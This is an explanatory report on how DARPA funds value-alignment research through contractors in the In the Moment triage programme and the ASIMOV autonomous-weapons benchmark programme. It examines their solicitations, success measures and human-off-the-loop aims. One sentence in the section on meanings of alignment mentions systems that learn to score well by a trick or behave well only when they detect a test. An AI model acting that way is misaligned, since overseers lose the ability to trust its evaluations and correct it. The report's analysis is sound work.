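# How defence agencies and contractors fund value-alignment research for decision-support AI

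## How defence research money reaches contractors, and what alignment means here

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds speculative research for the US Department of Defense, now styled the Department of War. Founded in 1958 in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, it funded work on the early internet, stealth aircraft and small GPS receivers. Since 2022 DARPA has also paid companies to measure human values and to build or test AI systems against them. The two main programmes are In the Moment, which tries to align AI decision-makers with individual experts in medical triage (deciding which casualties to treat first), and ASIMOV, which builds ethics benchmarks for autonomous weapons.

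The companies include Raytheon, part of the RTX group, and Lockheed Martin, along with smaller software firms such as Kitware and Soar Technology. These contractors mostly do alignment research with public money rather than their own. They do some of the work themselves and may pass the rest on to other firms or to universities, so "contractor funding" usually means public money that passes through a contractor. Contractors do sometimes put in their own money, and are expected to under certain kinds of agreement, but the ordinary DARPA contract covers their costs.

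### How a programme runs

DARPA operates no research laboratories. According to *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress (2021), 62% of the agency's research spending in fiscal year 2020, or about $2.3 billion, went to industry. Universities and colleges received 18%, and the government's own laboratories and other in-house researchers received 11%. DARPA is small by defence standards, with a budget of $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026.

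DARPA (2024) counted about 250 government employees at the agency, including nearly 100 programme managers, who together oversaw some 300 projects. The programme managers matter most here. They typically come from a university or a company, stay three to five years, and are expected to invent new programmes rather than look after old ones. The director and deputy director must approve each programme, but managers can choose proposals without peer review. At the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of basic science, managers generally inherit their programmes and have to use review panels.

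That freedom is a large part of why DARPA has a reputation for speed. It also means that the way one person frames a problem can shape the work of several companies for years. The Congressional Research Service recorded a related complaint that the agency may keep drawing on the same network of researchers because current and former managers find the new ones.

A manager's idea becomes public in a solicitation, which at DARPA is usually a Broad Agency Announcement. The agency uses it to describe the goals, divide the work into technical areas and set the measures of success. The process can move quickly. In the Moment's first manager, Matt Turek, described the idea in DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), a news release of 3 March. The solicitation, DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), followed on 14 March, and full proposals were due on 17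 May. Applicants proposing a theory of how trusted experts make life-and-death decisions, and a way to quantify it, had about nine weeks to prepare their proposals.

Reviewers judge each proposal on its own because the proposals do not answer a common statement of work. For In the Moment, the criteria were, in descending order of importance, scientific and technical merit, contribution to DARPA's mission (here, strengthening the technology base for national security), and realistic costs. Proposers earned no explicit credit for being useful to civilian AI safety, although good work could still be useful to it.

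The winners become "performers", DARPA's word for organisations that do research in a programme, and the agency pays them in stages. In the Moment had a first phase of 24 months and an optional second phase of 18. The evaluators were to finish the main first-phase tests by month 19, and DARPA planned to decide around month 21 which teams would continue. That decision depended on each team's results and on available funding. A possible third phase also required a government partner that wanted to use the technology. Performers therefore have good reason to aim for the measures in the solicitation, and a badly chosen measure can misdirect several years of research.

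DARPA funds proofs of concept and does not build systems for operational use. It hopes that a military service or a company will develop them further, a step it calls transition. A published result from one of these programmes needs more development before it can be fielded, and many are never fielded.

### Who signs, who works and who checks

The prime contractor holds an agreement directly with the government. It pays subcontractors to do part of the work under agreements between them and the prime. When a team bids, the prime submits the proposal, gathers the required information from every member and must justify the subcontractors' costs as well as its own.

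Outsiders can find it hard to tell which firms hold a defence contract and which work under another firm. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could take on different values in triage. Its authors worked at Kitware, Raytheon's BBN Technologies and Kairos Research, and they credited DARPA funding under two contract numbers. Because there were three companies but only two contracts, one firm may have been working under another, but the acknowledgement does not show which.

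DARPA's In the Moment programme also had a separate evaluator. To keep teams from evaluating their own work, DARPA barred any performer from holding both the evaluation award and an award for measuring human attributes or building the AI decision-makers. But the evaluator's independence is limited, like an internal auditor's. The same programme funds the evaluator and the teams it tests, DARPA alone decides on changes to the measures, and the solicitation gave the evaluator a role in reviewing the other teams' test questions as they wrote them.

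DARPA may well have funded an award that public records list under an Air Force or Army office. DARPA has its own contracts office that can make awards, but in 2016, according to DARPA, the military services made most of its awards on its behalf, partly because they could then help bring the technology into use.

The agreements themselves come in several kinds, which Nuckols (2025), in *DARPA Contracting*, laid out for prospective bidders:

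- With a procurement contract the government buys research for its own direct benefit, and DARPA reimburses the contractor's costs.
- With a grant the government supports work for the general public good, most often at a university.
- An "other transaction" is a negotiated agreement outside the normal procurement rules, meant mainly for firms that rarely work for the government, and it can pay either for a prototype or for research.

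These arrangements differ in who pays for the work. Under an other transaction for research, DARPA by default expects the performer to pay half the cost. Under the prototype rules that DARPA described in 2016, a team made up only of established defence contractors normally had to pay a third. Nuckols, however, matched traditional defence contractors with cost-reimbursement contracts, under which the public pays. That is therefore the usual arrangement for a company like Raytheon or Lockheed Martin.

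Performers generally keep ownership of the software and data they produce, while the government gets rights to use them. For In the Moment, DARPA strongly encouraged open-source release and did not expect to restrict publication of fundamental research. Hu and colleagues put their scenarios and code online. Outsiders can read much of the research the programme funded, but other defence research may not be as open.

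### Decision support, and where the person stands

Decision-support AI is software that takes in the facts of a situation and offers a recommendation, a ranking or a warning to a person, who then decides. In practice, whether a system supports decisions or makes them depends on how the people in charge set it up. Military writers describe these setups by where the human stands relative to the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting.

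A system with a human in the loop cannot act until someone approves, as when a medic reads the suggested order of treatment and confirms it. A system with a human on the loop acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A system with a human off the loop decides and acts without a person approving or supervising each decision.

By these definitions, "decision support" is too weak a term for what DARPA wanted from In the Moment. The agency asked for algorithms that could take over difficult decisions with the human off the loop, and it excluded approaches that would need a person in or on the loop to make those decisions. The experiments are much more limited than that goal. In the one by Hu and colleagues, language models read written scenarios and picked from fixed options, with no patients involved.

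The same software could advise a medic or make decisions on the medic's behalf, but its values matter more when it makes the decisions. A medic can overrule an adviser whose priorities seem wrong, but once the medic has handed the decision over, the system decides according to its own priorities. This is the practical reason DARPA, which wanted to know when people would hand over a decision, took an interest in values.

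### Three meanings of alignment

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives a common definition of AI alignment as the attempt to make a system work in accordance with human intentions and values. The definition doesn't specify whose intentions and values, and people who use the term answer that question differently.

Some researchers use "alignment" to mean that a system pursues what its developers intend. A system fails in this sense if it has learned in training to get a high score by some trick instead of doing the task, or to behave well only when it detects a test. Others mean that a system acts on values most people share, such as honesty or an aversion to harming others. The defence programmes mostly use a narrower meaning, in which a system is aligned if its decisions match the values of a chosen person or group. In the Moment uses the values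 of a trusted group of medical decision-makers, and later those of a single decision-maker. ASIMOV uses the principles that guide military personnel, including adherence to the commander's intent.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard technique in commercial AI, fits this narrower meaning poorly. It trains a reward model on people's preferences between answers, then uses that model's scores to shape what the AI system produces. Sorensen and colleagues point out that this assumes an average preference worth fitting and treats disagreement between people as noise. In triage that disagreement is central, and Hu and colleagues wrote that alignment in their setting "may vary from individual to individual".

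*ALIGN* (2025), which describes software for steering language models by prompt, illustrates the difference with an example in which a thief and someone who tried to stop the thief are both hurt. The baseline system, with no values specified, treats the thief first because the thief's injuries are worse. The user then sets an alignment target, the values the system should match. Here the target is a high level of "moral desert", the tendency to favour patients with more moral merit. The system now treats the other person first and gives moral merit as its reason.

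The second system is better aligned by the programme's measure, but someone who believes that doctors should treat by medical need alone would call it worse. This conflict extends beyond one example. Hu and colleagues scored models on their ability to match both high and low values of each attribute, meaning a measurable trait that shapes a person's decisions. One attribute was fairness, and they described a lack of it as, for instance, favouring friends, members of one's own group or people of high status. A model with a low-fairness target scores well by showing this kind of favouritism.

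A commander can therefore take a high alignment score to mean that the system chose roughly as a given surgeon would have on questions of a certain kind. The score doesn't measure whether the surgeon's values are good, or whether the system would behave the same way outside the test, which is what researchers who care about developers' intentions worry about most.

Civilian researchers have developed similar methods from a different starting point. Sorensen and colleagues define pluralistic alignment as making AI systems able to represent diverse human values and perspectives, and distinguish three ways to do it. An Overton-pluralistic model (after the Overton window, the range of views that a public finds acceptable) gives all the reasonable answers to a question. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some population would. A steerably pluralistic model answers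 a question in a way that faithfully reflects a chosen attribute.

In the case of the thief and the bystander, the Overton model would lay out the arguments for treating each of them first. If 70% of doctors would start with the thief, the distributional model would choose the thief 70% of the time. The steerable model would choose whichever patient its target implied. A medic who can treat only one patient at a time needs a decision, and a commander will not want that decision to change from run to run, so it isn't surprising that the defence work has settled on steering.

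Steerable alignment means making a model able to match whichever values its user selects, instead of one fixed set. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) represents the selected values, or target, as a set of attributes, each scored between zero and one. Six attributes with seven possible levels each give 117,649 different targets.

The motives for building steerable models differ more than the methods. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) presents pluralistic alignment as an alternative to a "Silicon Valley default", and describes serving particular cultures better as a popular use of steering. DARPA wanted steerable systems because rules of engagement and commanders' intentions change from one situation to the next. A model tuned to a single hospital commander fully meets the technical definition of steerable, but it represents only that person's view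 while it runs, so it is hard to call it pluralistic.

Steering also requires someone to decide which values a model may take on. Sorensen and colleagues favour models that can match many attributes within an acceptable range, excluding some, such as hate speech. They also warn that broad attributes can reduce people to stereotypes. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that someone with malicious aims could use their method to align a model with those aims.

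## What DARPA asked for in the In the Moment programme

In the Moment began with a problem in testing software. Developers usually judge an AI system by comparing its answers with correct ones, called ground truth. This works for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs and one of DARPA's examples, because people agree about what each photograph shows. But in battlefield triage, two experienced surgeons may treat the same casualties in a different order without either being plainly wrong. Without agreed answers, developers can't calculate an error rate for commanders to consider when deciding whether to use the system.

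DARPA used the term "difficult domains" for settings where trusted people often disagree, no right answer exists, and decision-makers face uncertainty, time pressure, short supplies and conflicting values. The agency mentioned disaster relief as an example but chose triage for its tests, starting with small military units far from a hospital and moving on to mass-casualty events.

The definition doesn't distinguish between two kinds of disagreement. Surgeons may disagree about which patient will survive an hour's wait, and the outcome will eventually show who was right. They may also disagree about whether to treat a comrade before a stranger with the same wound, which no later fact can settle. Copying the surgeons is reasonable when they disagree about values, but when they disagree about survival it may just reproduce their mistakes.

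In 2022 DARPA listed subject expertise among the attributes it might encode, along with risk tolerance and values. Its *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), written for small firms bidding on related work, instead defined an attribute as something that shapes an expert's decisions "outside of their competence and expertise". Under that definition, a system could match a surgeon's attributes perfectly and still be bad at medicine, so somebody has to test its competence separately.

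The idea for measuring systems without a set of correct answers came from medical imaging. Radiologists often draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places, so researchers collect many drawings and accept an algorithm's line if it falls within the experts' spread. In DARPA's 2022 announcement, Turek, the programme's first manager, proposed doing the same with decisions. The analogy is useful but imperfect, because DARPA says triage has no correct answer equivalent to an organ's real edge. A line within the spread is probably close to that edge, whereas in triage, falling within the spread shows only that a system's decisions resemble the experts'.

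### The case against fixed values

DARPA didn't want the simpler approach of agreeing on the values once and building them in, and it used self-driving cars to explain why. Once a car's developers and policymakers have agreed how much weight to give various risks, the developers can write those weights into the simulator that trains the car. The driver has no say in this and no independent way to find out how cautious the car is. DARPA thought this might be reasonable on the road, where the rules hardly change from day to day and insurance can soften the consequences when the car does something its driver would not have done.

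Armed forces have no equivalent insurance. Their rules of engagement (orders on when and how they may use force) and the commander's intent (what the commander wants an operation to achieve) can change even during a mission.

That is a good argument for a system that accepts new instructions, but a weaker one for the system DARPA went on to describe, which would get its rules and values from different sources. The algorithm would take rules of engagement and commander's intent from written documents, and values from people's answers to test questions. In future military use, people would answer those questions before deployment, so a measure of a surgeon's appetite for risk, for example, would not reflect a later change of mission by headquarters.

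DARPA partly answered this. It wanted attributes that people could understand and use to pick a decision-maker suited to the situation. A commander might choose a cautious profile for one mission and a bolder one for the next, but then the commander is doing the adapting. The contrast with fixed objectives has also weakened somewhat since 2022, because language models can take written instructions when they are used.

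### Trust as willingness to delegate

DARPA had no error rate to give people a reason to trust the system, so it wanted the alignment score to provide one. It took its idea of trust from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The person who trusts expects the other party to do something important, whether or not they can monitor or control that party.

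In Mayer and colleagues' model, a person starts with some general readiness to trust and judges how trustworthy the other party is by that party's ability, benevolence and integrity. The person takes the risk if their trust exceeds the risk they perceive. The outcome changes how trustworthy the other party seems next time.

DARPA fitted its programme into this model. Attributes such as risk tolerance would contribute to how trustworthy the algorithm seemed, the alignment score would represent perceived risk, and handing over the decision would count as taking the risk. A big practical advantage is that an experimenter can offer people several decision-makers and record which one they choose. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, contrasted this approach with the AI community's habit of looking for trust in technical performance.

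However, similarity is not one of the three qualities in the original model. A surgeon who knows he is reckless might trust a machine less if it is reckless too. Experiments have to test whether similarity produces trust, and by 2025 DARPA was openly calling this a hypothesis. People can also trust too readily. Someone may be glad to delegate to a machine that shares his bad habits, but that would not be the "appropriate" trust DARPA wrote about.

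DARPA gave two examples of eventual use, and the trust model fits the first much better than the second. In the first, a combat support hospital, a senior surgeon would probably be accountable for every decision there, including a machine's. Software tuned to that surgeon resembles the person who must trust it. In the second, soldiers with little medical training triage casualties in the field using software modelled on a group of respected experts, whom they may never have met. A high alignment score with the experts doesn't measure how closely the software matches the soldiers, who would have to trust it because experts know better.

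### How the four technical areas fit together

DARPA divided the work into four parts, and its *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) named the organisations responsible for each. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology would measure decision-makers, and Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research would build aligned algorithms. CACI would evaluate both efforts. The Institute for Defense Analyses and the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security would share the policy work.

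DARPA required the measurement teams to start from an existing theory of how people make decisions rather than develop a wholly new one. They would use the theory to choose attributes and write scenarios containing probes, the questions that reveal those attributes. A probe might ask whether to send a medic across open ground to a casualty who may already be dead. Most probes would have fixed options, and a team could use at most hundreds of probes in each domain. DARPA also wanted "psychological fidelity", meaning scenarios should put people through the same thinking and stress as the real decision, for instance by running a clock or withholding information.

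A person's answers to the probes place them in an attribute space, which has one axis for each attribute. DARPA sketched a space with two axes, one running from avoiding risk to tolerating it and the other from "satisficing" (taking the first option that is good enough) to "maximising" (holding out for the best). When a group of trusted experts answers the same probes, their positions form a reference distribution, which shows how common each combination of attributes is among them.

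The alignment score compares the decision-maker under test with the distribution of experts. If *x* is the decision-maker's position and *p*(*x*) is the density of experts there, the score should be high where *p*(*x*) is high and low in the tails. It would normally run from 0 (no alignment) to 1 (full alignment), though teams could propose another scale and another way of representing the experts.

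DARPA asked bidders to explain how their scores would handle a group whose members cluster around more than one position. For example, if three of five surgeons are cautious and two are bold, a system halfway between the groups would match the average surgeon but resemble none of the five, so it should score badly.

Five surgeons is also a realistic number, since DARPA expected the evaluator to supply perhaps three to five trusted experts for the official tests, although the measurement teams would recruit others for development. With so few people, one unusual surgeon can substantially shift a distribution over several attributes, and the "largest cluster" may be two or three individuals.

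The builders received the measurement teams' software and reference distributions and had to produce algorithms that could answer the same probes. DARPA suggested regularisation, a mathematical technique that would balance the facts of a case against a preference for certain attributes. In a simple version, the algorithm scores each option on the facts and adds a weighted bonus for fitting the alignment target. If the weight is zero, the target has no effect, and the algorithm serves as a baseline decision-maker for comparison.

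Bidders could suggest other methods. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes one in which a language model rates the options against each attribute and simple arithmetic picks the option closest to the target. All the algorithms had to work with attributes from more than one measurement team and with new scenarios. DARPA also restricted them to medical and military knowledge from documents the programme supplied.

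The evaluator provided those documents and the simulated environment, recruited the people and ran the tests. The written rule separating it from the builders and measurers was strict, covering subcontractors and individual staff as well as prime contractors. But every performer also had to sign an agreement to share data and coordinate work, and negotiating that agreement was part of the evaluator's job.

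*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, presents the evaluation team's findings, but its list of primary researchers includes staff from Kitware and Raytheon BBN, whose work the evaluation team was there to judge. Joint authorship is common in science and doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it does make them the programme's own account of itself rather than an outside audit.

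The policy team advised the others on military rules and led the programme's ethics process. It also had to draft a certification model, a set of criteria for deciding when forces could adopt algorithmic triage and who would benefit. DARPA asked it to recommend changes to Pentagon policy that would make the best use of the technology. The same team was therefore both questioning the technology and preparing for its adoption. Those jobs can conflict, although people who understand the ethical problems are well placed to write such criteria.

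### What counted as success

DARPA set preliminary targets for the 24-month first phase and the 18-month second.

| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation preference for the aligned decision-maker over the baseline | 60% | 85% (80% elsewhere in the same document) |
| Intraclass correlation between alignment score and reported trust | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| How narrowly builders can align an algorithm | With the largest cluster of experts | With one expert |

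For the delegation measure, triage professionals would see decisions from an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm and a human expert, without knowing which was which, and then say which decision-maker they would delegate to. DARPA gave no reason for the two different Phase 2 figures. Kitware has worked to the higher figure, and McVay and colleagues reported reaching exactly 85% in a triage experiment.

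The Phase 1 target was modest, since guessing between two decision-makers would give 50%. The comparison isolates what alignment adds, because the baseline is the same software without an alignment target. That is good experimental design, but it doesn't show whether people want to delegate at all, because medics who would rather make every decision themselves can still prefer one algorithm to the other.

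Similarly, hiding whether a person or a machine made the decisions stops people from rating a machine lower because it is a machine, so the experiment can test how they judge the decisions themselves. But a medic on a battlefield would know, and might refuse to hand casualties to software even if they would hand them to an anonymous colleague with the right priorities. This refusal is part of what DARPA needs to understand.

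The second target uses intraclass correlation, a statistic close to 1 when two sets of ratings agree and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Here it compares the alignment score with people's answers to a trust questionnaire. DARPA described 0.25 to 0.4 as a medium correlation for trust measures and anything above 0.4 as strong. Even with a correlation of 0.5, the alignment score could track trust across a group but be wrong about many of the people in it.

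For the alignment measure, the evaluator would mark out a region of the attribute space and check whether the builders could move their algorithm into it, perhaps using probes it had held back. In Phase 1 the region covered the largest cluster of experts. This is an odd choice for a programme founded on expert disagreement, because an algorithm could pass by matching only the most common type of surgeon. Phase 2 avoids this problem by basing the region on one person's attributes, but that region is smaller and so harder to reach.

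None of these targets measures how many simulated patients survive. This follows from the premise that difficult decisions have no right answer, but it means a team could meet every target with a system whose decisions lead to deaths that a better doctor would have prevented.

### Open code and publication

DARPA encouraged teams to release their work as open source, and a team that offered the government less than unlimited rights had to justify the restriction. The agency expected the research to need no classified material. Anyone who wanted to use even controlled unclassified information, such as restricted technical data, had to show that it would lead to a dramatic improvement.

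DARPA kept the right to require its permission before publication if the research was likely to reveal the performance of critical military systems.

The programme seems to have been open in practice. Kitware has released its decision-makers as open source and counts 60 programme-related publications with its university collaborators. In 2025 these included nine papers at ACL, a leading language technology conference, and five at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The publications regularly put a military programme's alignment research in front of civilian researchers, though the count doesn't measure whether anyone found it useful.

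### Off the loop or decision support

DARPA excluded methods that need a person in or on the loop, both during the programme's tests and in operational use. This is the hardest part of the solicitation to reconcile with later descriptions of the programme. The agency also excluded research that dealt only with human decision-making and did not help to build algorithmic decision-makers, so a team with an idea for improving medics' judgement would have had to turn it into software that could decide for them.

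DARPA said that it focused on off-the-loop decisions, in which a machine acts alone, to understand the limits of its framework. Such decisions are the hardest test of whether alignment can justify trust. The hospital example also suggests a practical reason. A senior surgeon can't check every decision in a mass-casualty event, so DARPA wanted to tune the algorithm to the surgeon in advance, until the surgeon was ready to let it work alone.

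When DARPA announced the performers in June 2023, Turek described a larger role for people. He expected the research to support both fully automated decisions and semi-automated ones in which humans could override the algorithm. Two months later, Raytheon BBN's lead researcher, Alice Leung, gave a description closer to the original aim. In a company release that ASDNews carried as *DARPA Taps RTX to Attune AI Decisions to Human Values*, she described AI that people would allow "to make decisions independently in uncontrolled environments".

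DARPA's podcast episode *When should machines decide?* (2024), with the new programme manager, Patrick Shafto, still introduced In the Moment as work on algorithms that people trust to decide independently. The following August, DARPA's *SBIR*, a call for small firms to do supporting research, referred to the expansion of "human off the loop" algorithms. It described future systems that could work with, for or in place of human decision-makers.

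Kitware describes its work as decision support more often than any other performer, though not consistently. It says that the AI assists people in Phase 1, but that the purpose of Phase 2 is human-off-the-loop delegation. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) puts more emphasis on support, describing a system that "supports human judgment rather than overriding it". The same article wrongly reports DARPA's 60% and 85% targets as the share of human decisions that people delegate to AI. The targets measure preference for one algorithm over another, so this error would make the programme sound far more ambitious about replacing people than its tests are.

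Some of the difference probably comes from the articles' intended readers. Kitware's articles also invite hospitals, emergency services and companies to work with it, and many of those customers will want software that advises them. The same software can serve both purposes, and McVay and colleagues suggest uses of both kinds, such as emergency back-up for medics and decision support for people who represent patients' wishes.

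The targets are better evidence of what DARPA was paying for. In the Moment's main targets measure whom people delegate to, whether the alignment score tracks trust, and how closely an algorithm can match an expert. DARPA did not set out to measure success at decision support, which would require comparing medics working with and without the system's advice and checking whether they followed bad advice. The programme may well produce useful decision support anyway.

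Operational forces have been more cautious. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the command was keeping a human in the loop for all its agents' work while it decided which tasks they might eventually do alone. In the Moment had by then expanded into cyber defence too.

### From triage to cybersecurity

DARPA originally planned to spend Phase 2 on mass-casualty triage. According to Kitware, the company's work moved to cybersecurity when the phase began in April 2025. Cybersecurity defenders have to balance confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered) and availability (keeping it usable). For example, disconnecting an infected server may protect the patient records on it, but doctors then can't read them.

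DARPA still called battlefield triage a key use in 2025, when it told bidders, "We just added cyber defense". That October, military medics in Britain took part in trials with simulated mass-casualty scenarios. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes how the medics first answered questions designed to measure their attributes, on a desktop and then in virtual reality. They then reviewed the decisions of a "medic" whose priorities either matched or clashed with their own, and learned only afterwards that the "medic" was an AI.

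DARPA said it added cyber defence to explore generality more systematically, and it is a demanding test. One of the triage attributes, the tendency to favour casualties from one's own unit, has no obvious equivalent in defending servers. If a person's attributes in triage don't predict their choices in cyber defence, the programme may have measured habits specific to medicine rather than the general decision-making traits it hoped for.

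DARPA was still working on this foundation during Phase 2. In its August 2025 call for small firms, it asked for research to validate the hypothesis that attributes can be identified and measured and that they connect meaningfully to people's decisions. It also told bidders that it had no standard set of attributes and wanted one that would predict trust. Phase 1 may still have succeeded, because a few attributes can work well in triage without applying anywhere else. But DARPA had originally planned to identify and characterise trusted decision-makers by the end of Phase 1, and three years after the programme's solicitation it was still asking which characteristics to use.

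CoVar (2026), a small company that had already built software for ASIMOV, received one of the resulting awards. In April 2026, it announced that it would develop a plug-in to help align AI systems with the personalities and concerns of important decision-makers.

DARPA now describes In the Moment more as an investigation than it did in 2022. On the programme's official page, *In the Moment*, it gives the purpose as finding out whether alignment with individual people affects their willingness to delegate. One of the four goals is now a theory that predicts decisions and delegation across domains. The others are measuring how people decide, testing them in virtual reality, and building algorithms that can align with them. DARPA contrasts this with research on chat systems, where it describes the main goal of alignment as avoiding noxious behaviour. That description omits the large body of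 alignment research on whether a system pursues what its developers intend, which matters at least as much once nobody is supervising the system's decisions.

The 18-month phase that started in April 2025 was originally scheduled to finish around October 2026. At the start of December 2026, the programme page was still in the present tense. Someone had edited it recently, because it called AI "super intelligence", a term that the Trump administration had adopted for official documents only in October. But the new term is weak evidence that research is continuing, and the page gave neither final Phase 2 results nor a partner for the possible third phase.

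## What DARPA asked for in the ASIMOV programme

DARPA's other main programme, ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), is meant to grade machines. It therefore needs right answers, or at least agreed ones, whereas In the Moment assumed that difficult decisions have no right answer. ASIMOV's name alludes to Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer who invented the Three Laws of Robotics and wrote stories about how they could fail.

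DARPA published its solicitation, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), on 25 January. The agency asked for benchmarks, or standard tests, to measure the "ethical difficulty" of a military task and an autonomous system's readiness to perform it. Looking for a radar truck in an empty desert is an ethically easy task for a drone. The task is much harder if the truck is next to a school, and a drone that was ready for the desert may not be ready for this.

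ASIMOV funds benchmarks but not the development of the systems they test. Performers had to test their benchmarks on existing software whose workings they could inspect, and the agency would not fund new algorithms in either phase. DARPA (2024) repeated this when it announced seven contracts that December, saying the programme was not building weapons or designing algorithms for autonomous systems.

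Testing a system is hard to separate from building it, because developers can use a good test to improve the system. Saab, which worked on the programme, described its method of making scenarios gradually harder as a way to help autonomous systems learn ethically aligned actions. DARPA also argued that quantitative standards would be critical to wider acceptance of autonomy. Crash tests also help car makers, so this does not discredit the research, but ASIMOV may well make autonomous weapons easier to adopt.

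### Why autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons go beyond decision support. They have no universal definition, but according to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), the most commonly cited one comes from a Pentagon directive and covers any system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A person may still watch the system, but no one has to approve each strike.

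DARPA chose weapons because it considered them the hardest case, and reasoned that a benchmark able to handle them would meet the highest possible bar. Self-driving cars and language models have plenty of training data and fairly controlled surroundings, whereas a weapon has to work with little information against an enemy who is trying to deceive it. Such a benchmark would not necessarily transfer to easier cases. For example, a hospital would learn very little about triage software from a test built around no-strike lists and estimates of civilian damage.

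ASIMOV takes its values from the military as an institution, whereas the In the Moment programme takes them from individual experts. DARPA defined military operational values as the principles, standards or qualities that guide military personnel's actions and decisions during operations. It limited the work to doctrine, the laws of war, rules of engagement and ethical standards that could be written as a list. One of DARPA's reasons for building in military values concerned effectiveness rather than ethics, as it said its recent programmes had performed better when they did so.

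Adherence to the commander's intent was a "key facet" of the programme. This is an awkward thing to include in a test of ethics, because a commander can intend something wrong. DARPA seems to have recognised this, since the harder scenarios it suggested for Phase 2 included commands that create dilemmas under the laws of war.

### From a principle to a number

The Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020 and reaffirmed them in 2021. The Department of Defense's *Memo Outlines DOD Plans for Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives the wording, which comes to roughly this:

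- Responsible: personnel use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant people understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness in those uses throughout its life.
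- Governable: systems fulfil their intended functions, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and have some means of deactivation if they misbehave.

Most of these principles are promises about people and organisations, and performers had to turn them into something a computer could count. They would first split each principle into "key attributes", which are criteria for a system, unlike In the Moment's attributes, which are traits of a person. They would then break each key attribute into values, actions and behaviours, and each of those into observables, which are data that a tester can extract from a trial. DARPA's examples included the distance to people and property, the estimate of collateral damage, and whether the weapon could have moved to another target.

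DARPA's examples show how hard it is to score a system against these principles. Its example of "equitable" was that developers had taken deliberate steps to minimise bias, which a simulated flight cannot reveal. Its example of "reliable" was the ability to deactivate a misbehaving system, which the Defense Department's wording puts under "governable". That misplacement is minor, but two competent teams could likewise sort the same behaviour under different principles and give the same weapon different scores.

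DARPA wanted the scores to take the form of "autonomy readiness levels", similar to the technology readiness levels that engineers have used since the 1970s to describe how far an invention has developed. A weapon might be at level 5 for "responsible" and level 8 for "equitable". The agency expected ASIMOV to produce only a template for weapons, not a complete scale.

The comparison with technology is a little misleading, because an engine that reaches a high level normally stays there, while a drone's ethical readiness can be lost when it flies from a desert into a city. DARPA allowed for this by tying scores to particular scenarios. Even so, "readiness" is a strong word for a test result. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which describes another military benchmark, treats a strong score on it as evidence of competence on structured questions, not of readiness for autonomous use.

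### Reference, instance and approach

DARPA borrowed three terms from software architecture and explained them using the American electrical code. The code is a set of standards. Someone wiring a factory selects the sections that apply to factories, and this selection is the reference. A specific safety problem in that factory is an instance, and the electrician's way of dealing with it is an approach.

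In the ASIMOV programme, DARPA asked for a benchmark for autonomous weapons. The benchmark should first rate how ethically difficult a scenario is, such as a drone searching for a target on the ground, and then rate how well the algorithm controlling the drone behaves in it. Testers can run several algorithms through the same scenario and compare them.

DARPA asked for "test ports", points where testers can read information from inside the system, including its intermediate reasoning. Testers would learn too little from outcomes alone. If a drone doesn't fire at a truck near a school, it may have recognised the school or simply missed the truck. With test ports, they could judge a weapon's ethical performance separately from its technical performance. DARPA hoped that testers might one day count ethical false positives and false negatives, as engineers count an image classifier's errors.

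The test ports are the part of the solicitation closest to civilian safety researchers' concern about whether a system behaves well for the right reasons. They also place a real demand on manufacturers, since DARPA acknowledged that future weapons might have to be at least "gray box", meaning partly open to inspection. Some weapons may have nothing useful to inspect, because a neural network trained to go straight from camera images to actions need not contain a separate step for estimating civilian harm.

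### Coverage, repeatability and compactness

DARPA set three measures of success, all of which apply to the benchmark and not to the weapon.

| Measure | DARPA's worked example | Phase 1 target | Phase 2 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: the share of instances the benchmark can measure | 800 of 1,000 = 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability: the share of similar trials that get the same score | 30 of 50 = 60% | 68% | 95% |
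| Compactness: the full number of inputs divided by the smallest number that still works | 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5 | None | Undecided |

DARPA would count an instance towards coverage if the benchmark measured it "correctly, or without outputting an error". These standards differ, because a benchmark can run without an error and still give the wrong answer.

Repeatability has a similar ambiguity. To test it, the team makes small changes, such as closing one test port or replacing infrared images with radar, and checks whether the score changes. DARPA's formula counts how often the benchmark returns the *correct* level, but its example counts how often it returns the *same* one. (The 60% in that example would also fail the Phase 1 target.)

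Compactness matters because a test with a hundred inputs is expensive to run. The shortened benchmark had to keep 90% of the coverage achieved in Phase 1 while being 95% repeatable. A team that had only just reached 80% coverage would therefore have to cover 72% of instances, well short of the 95% target for Phase 2. DARPA left the exact definition to be settled during Phase 1. Shortening a test also risks dropping observables that matter but rarely affect the score, and recognising a surrender might be one of them.

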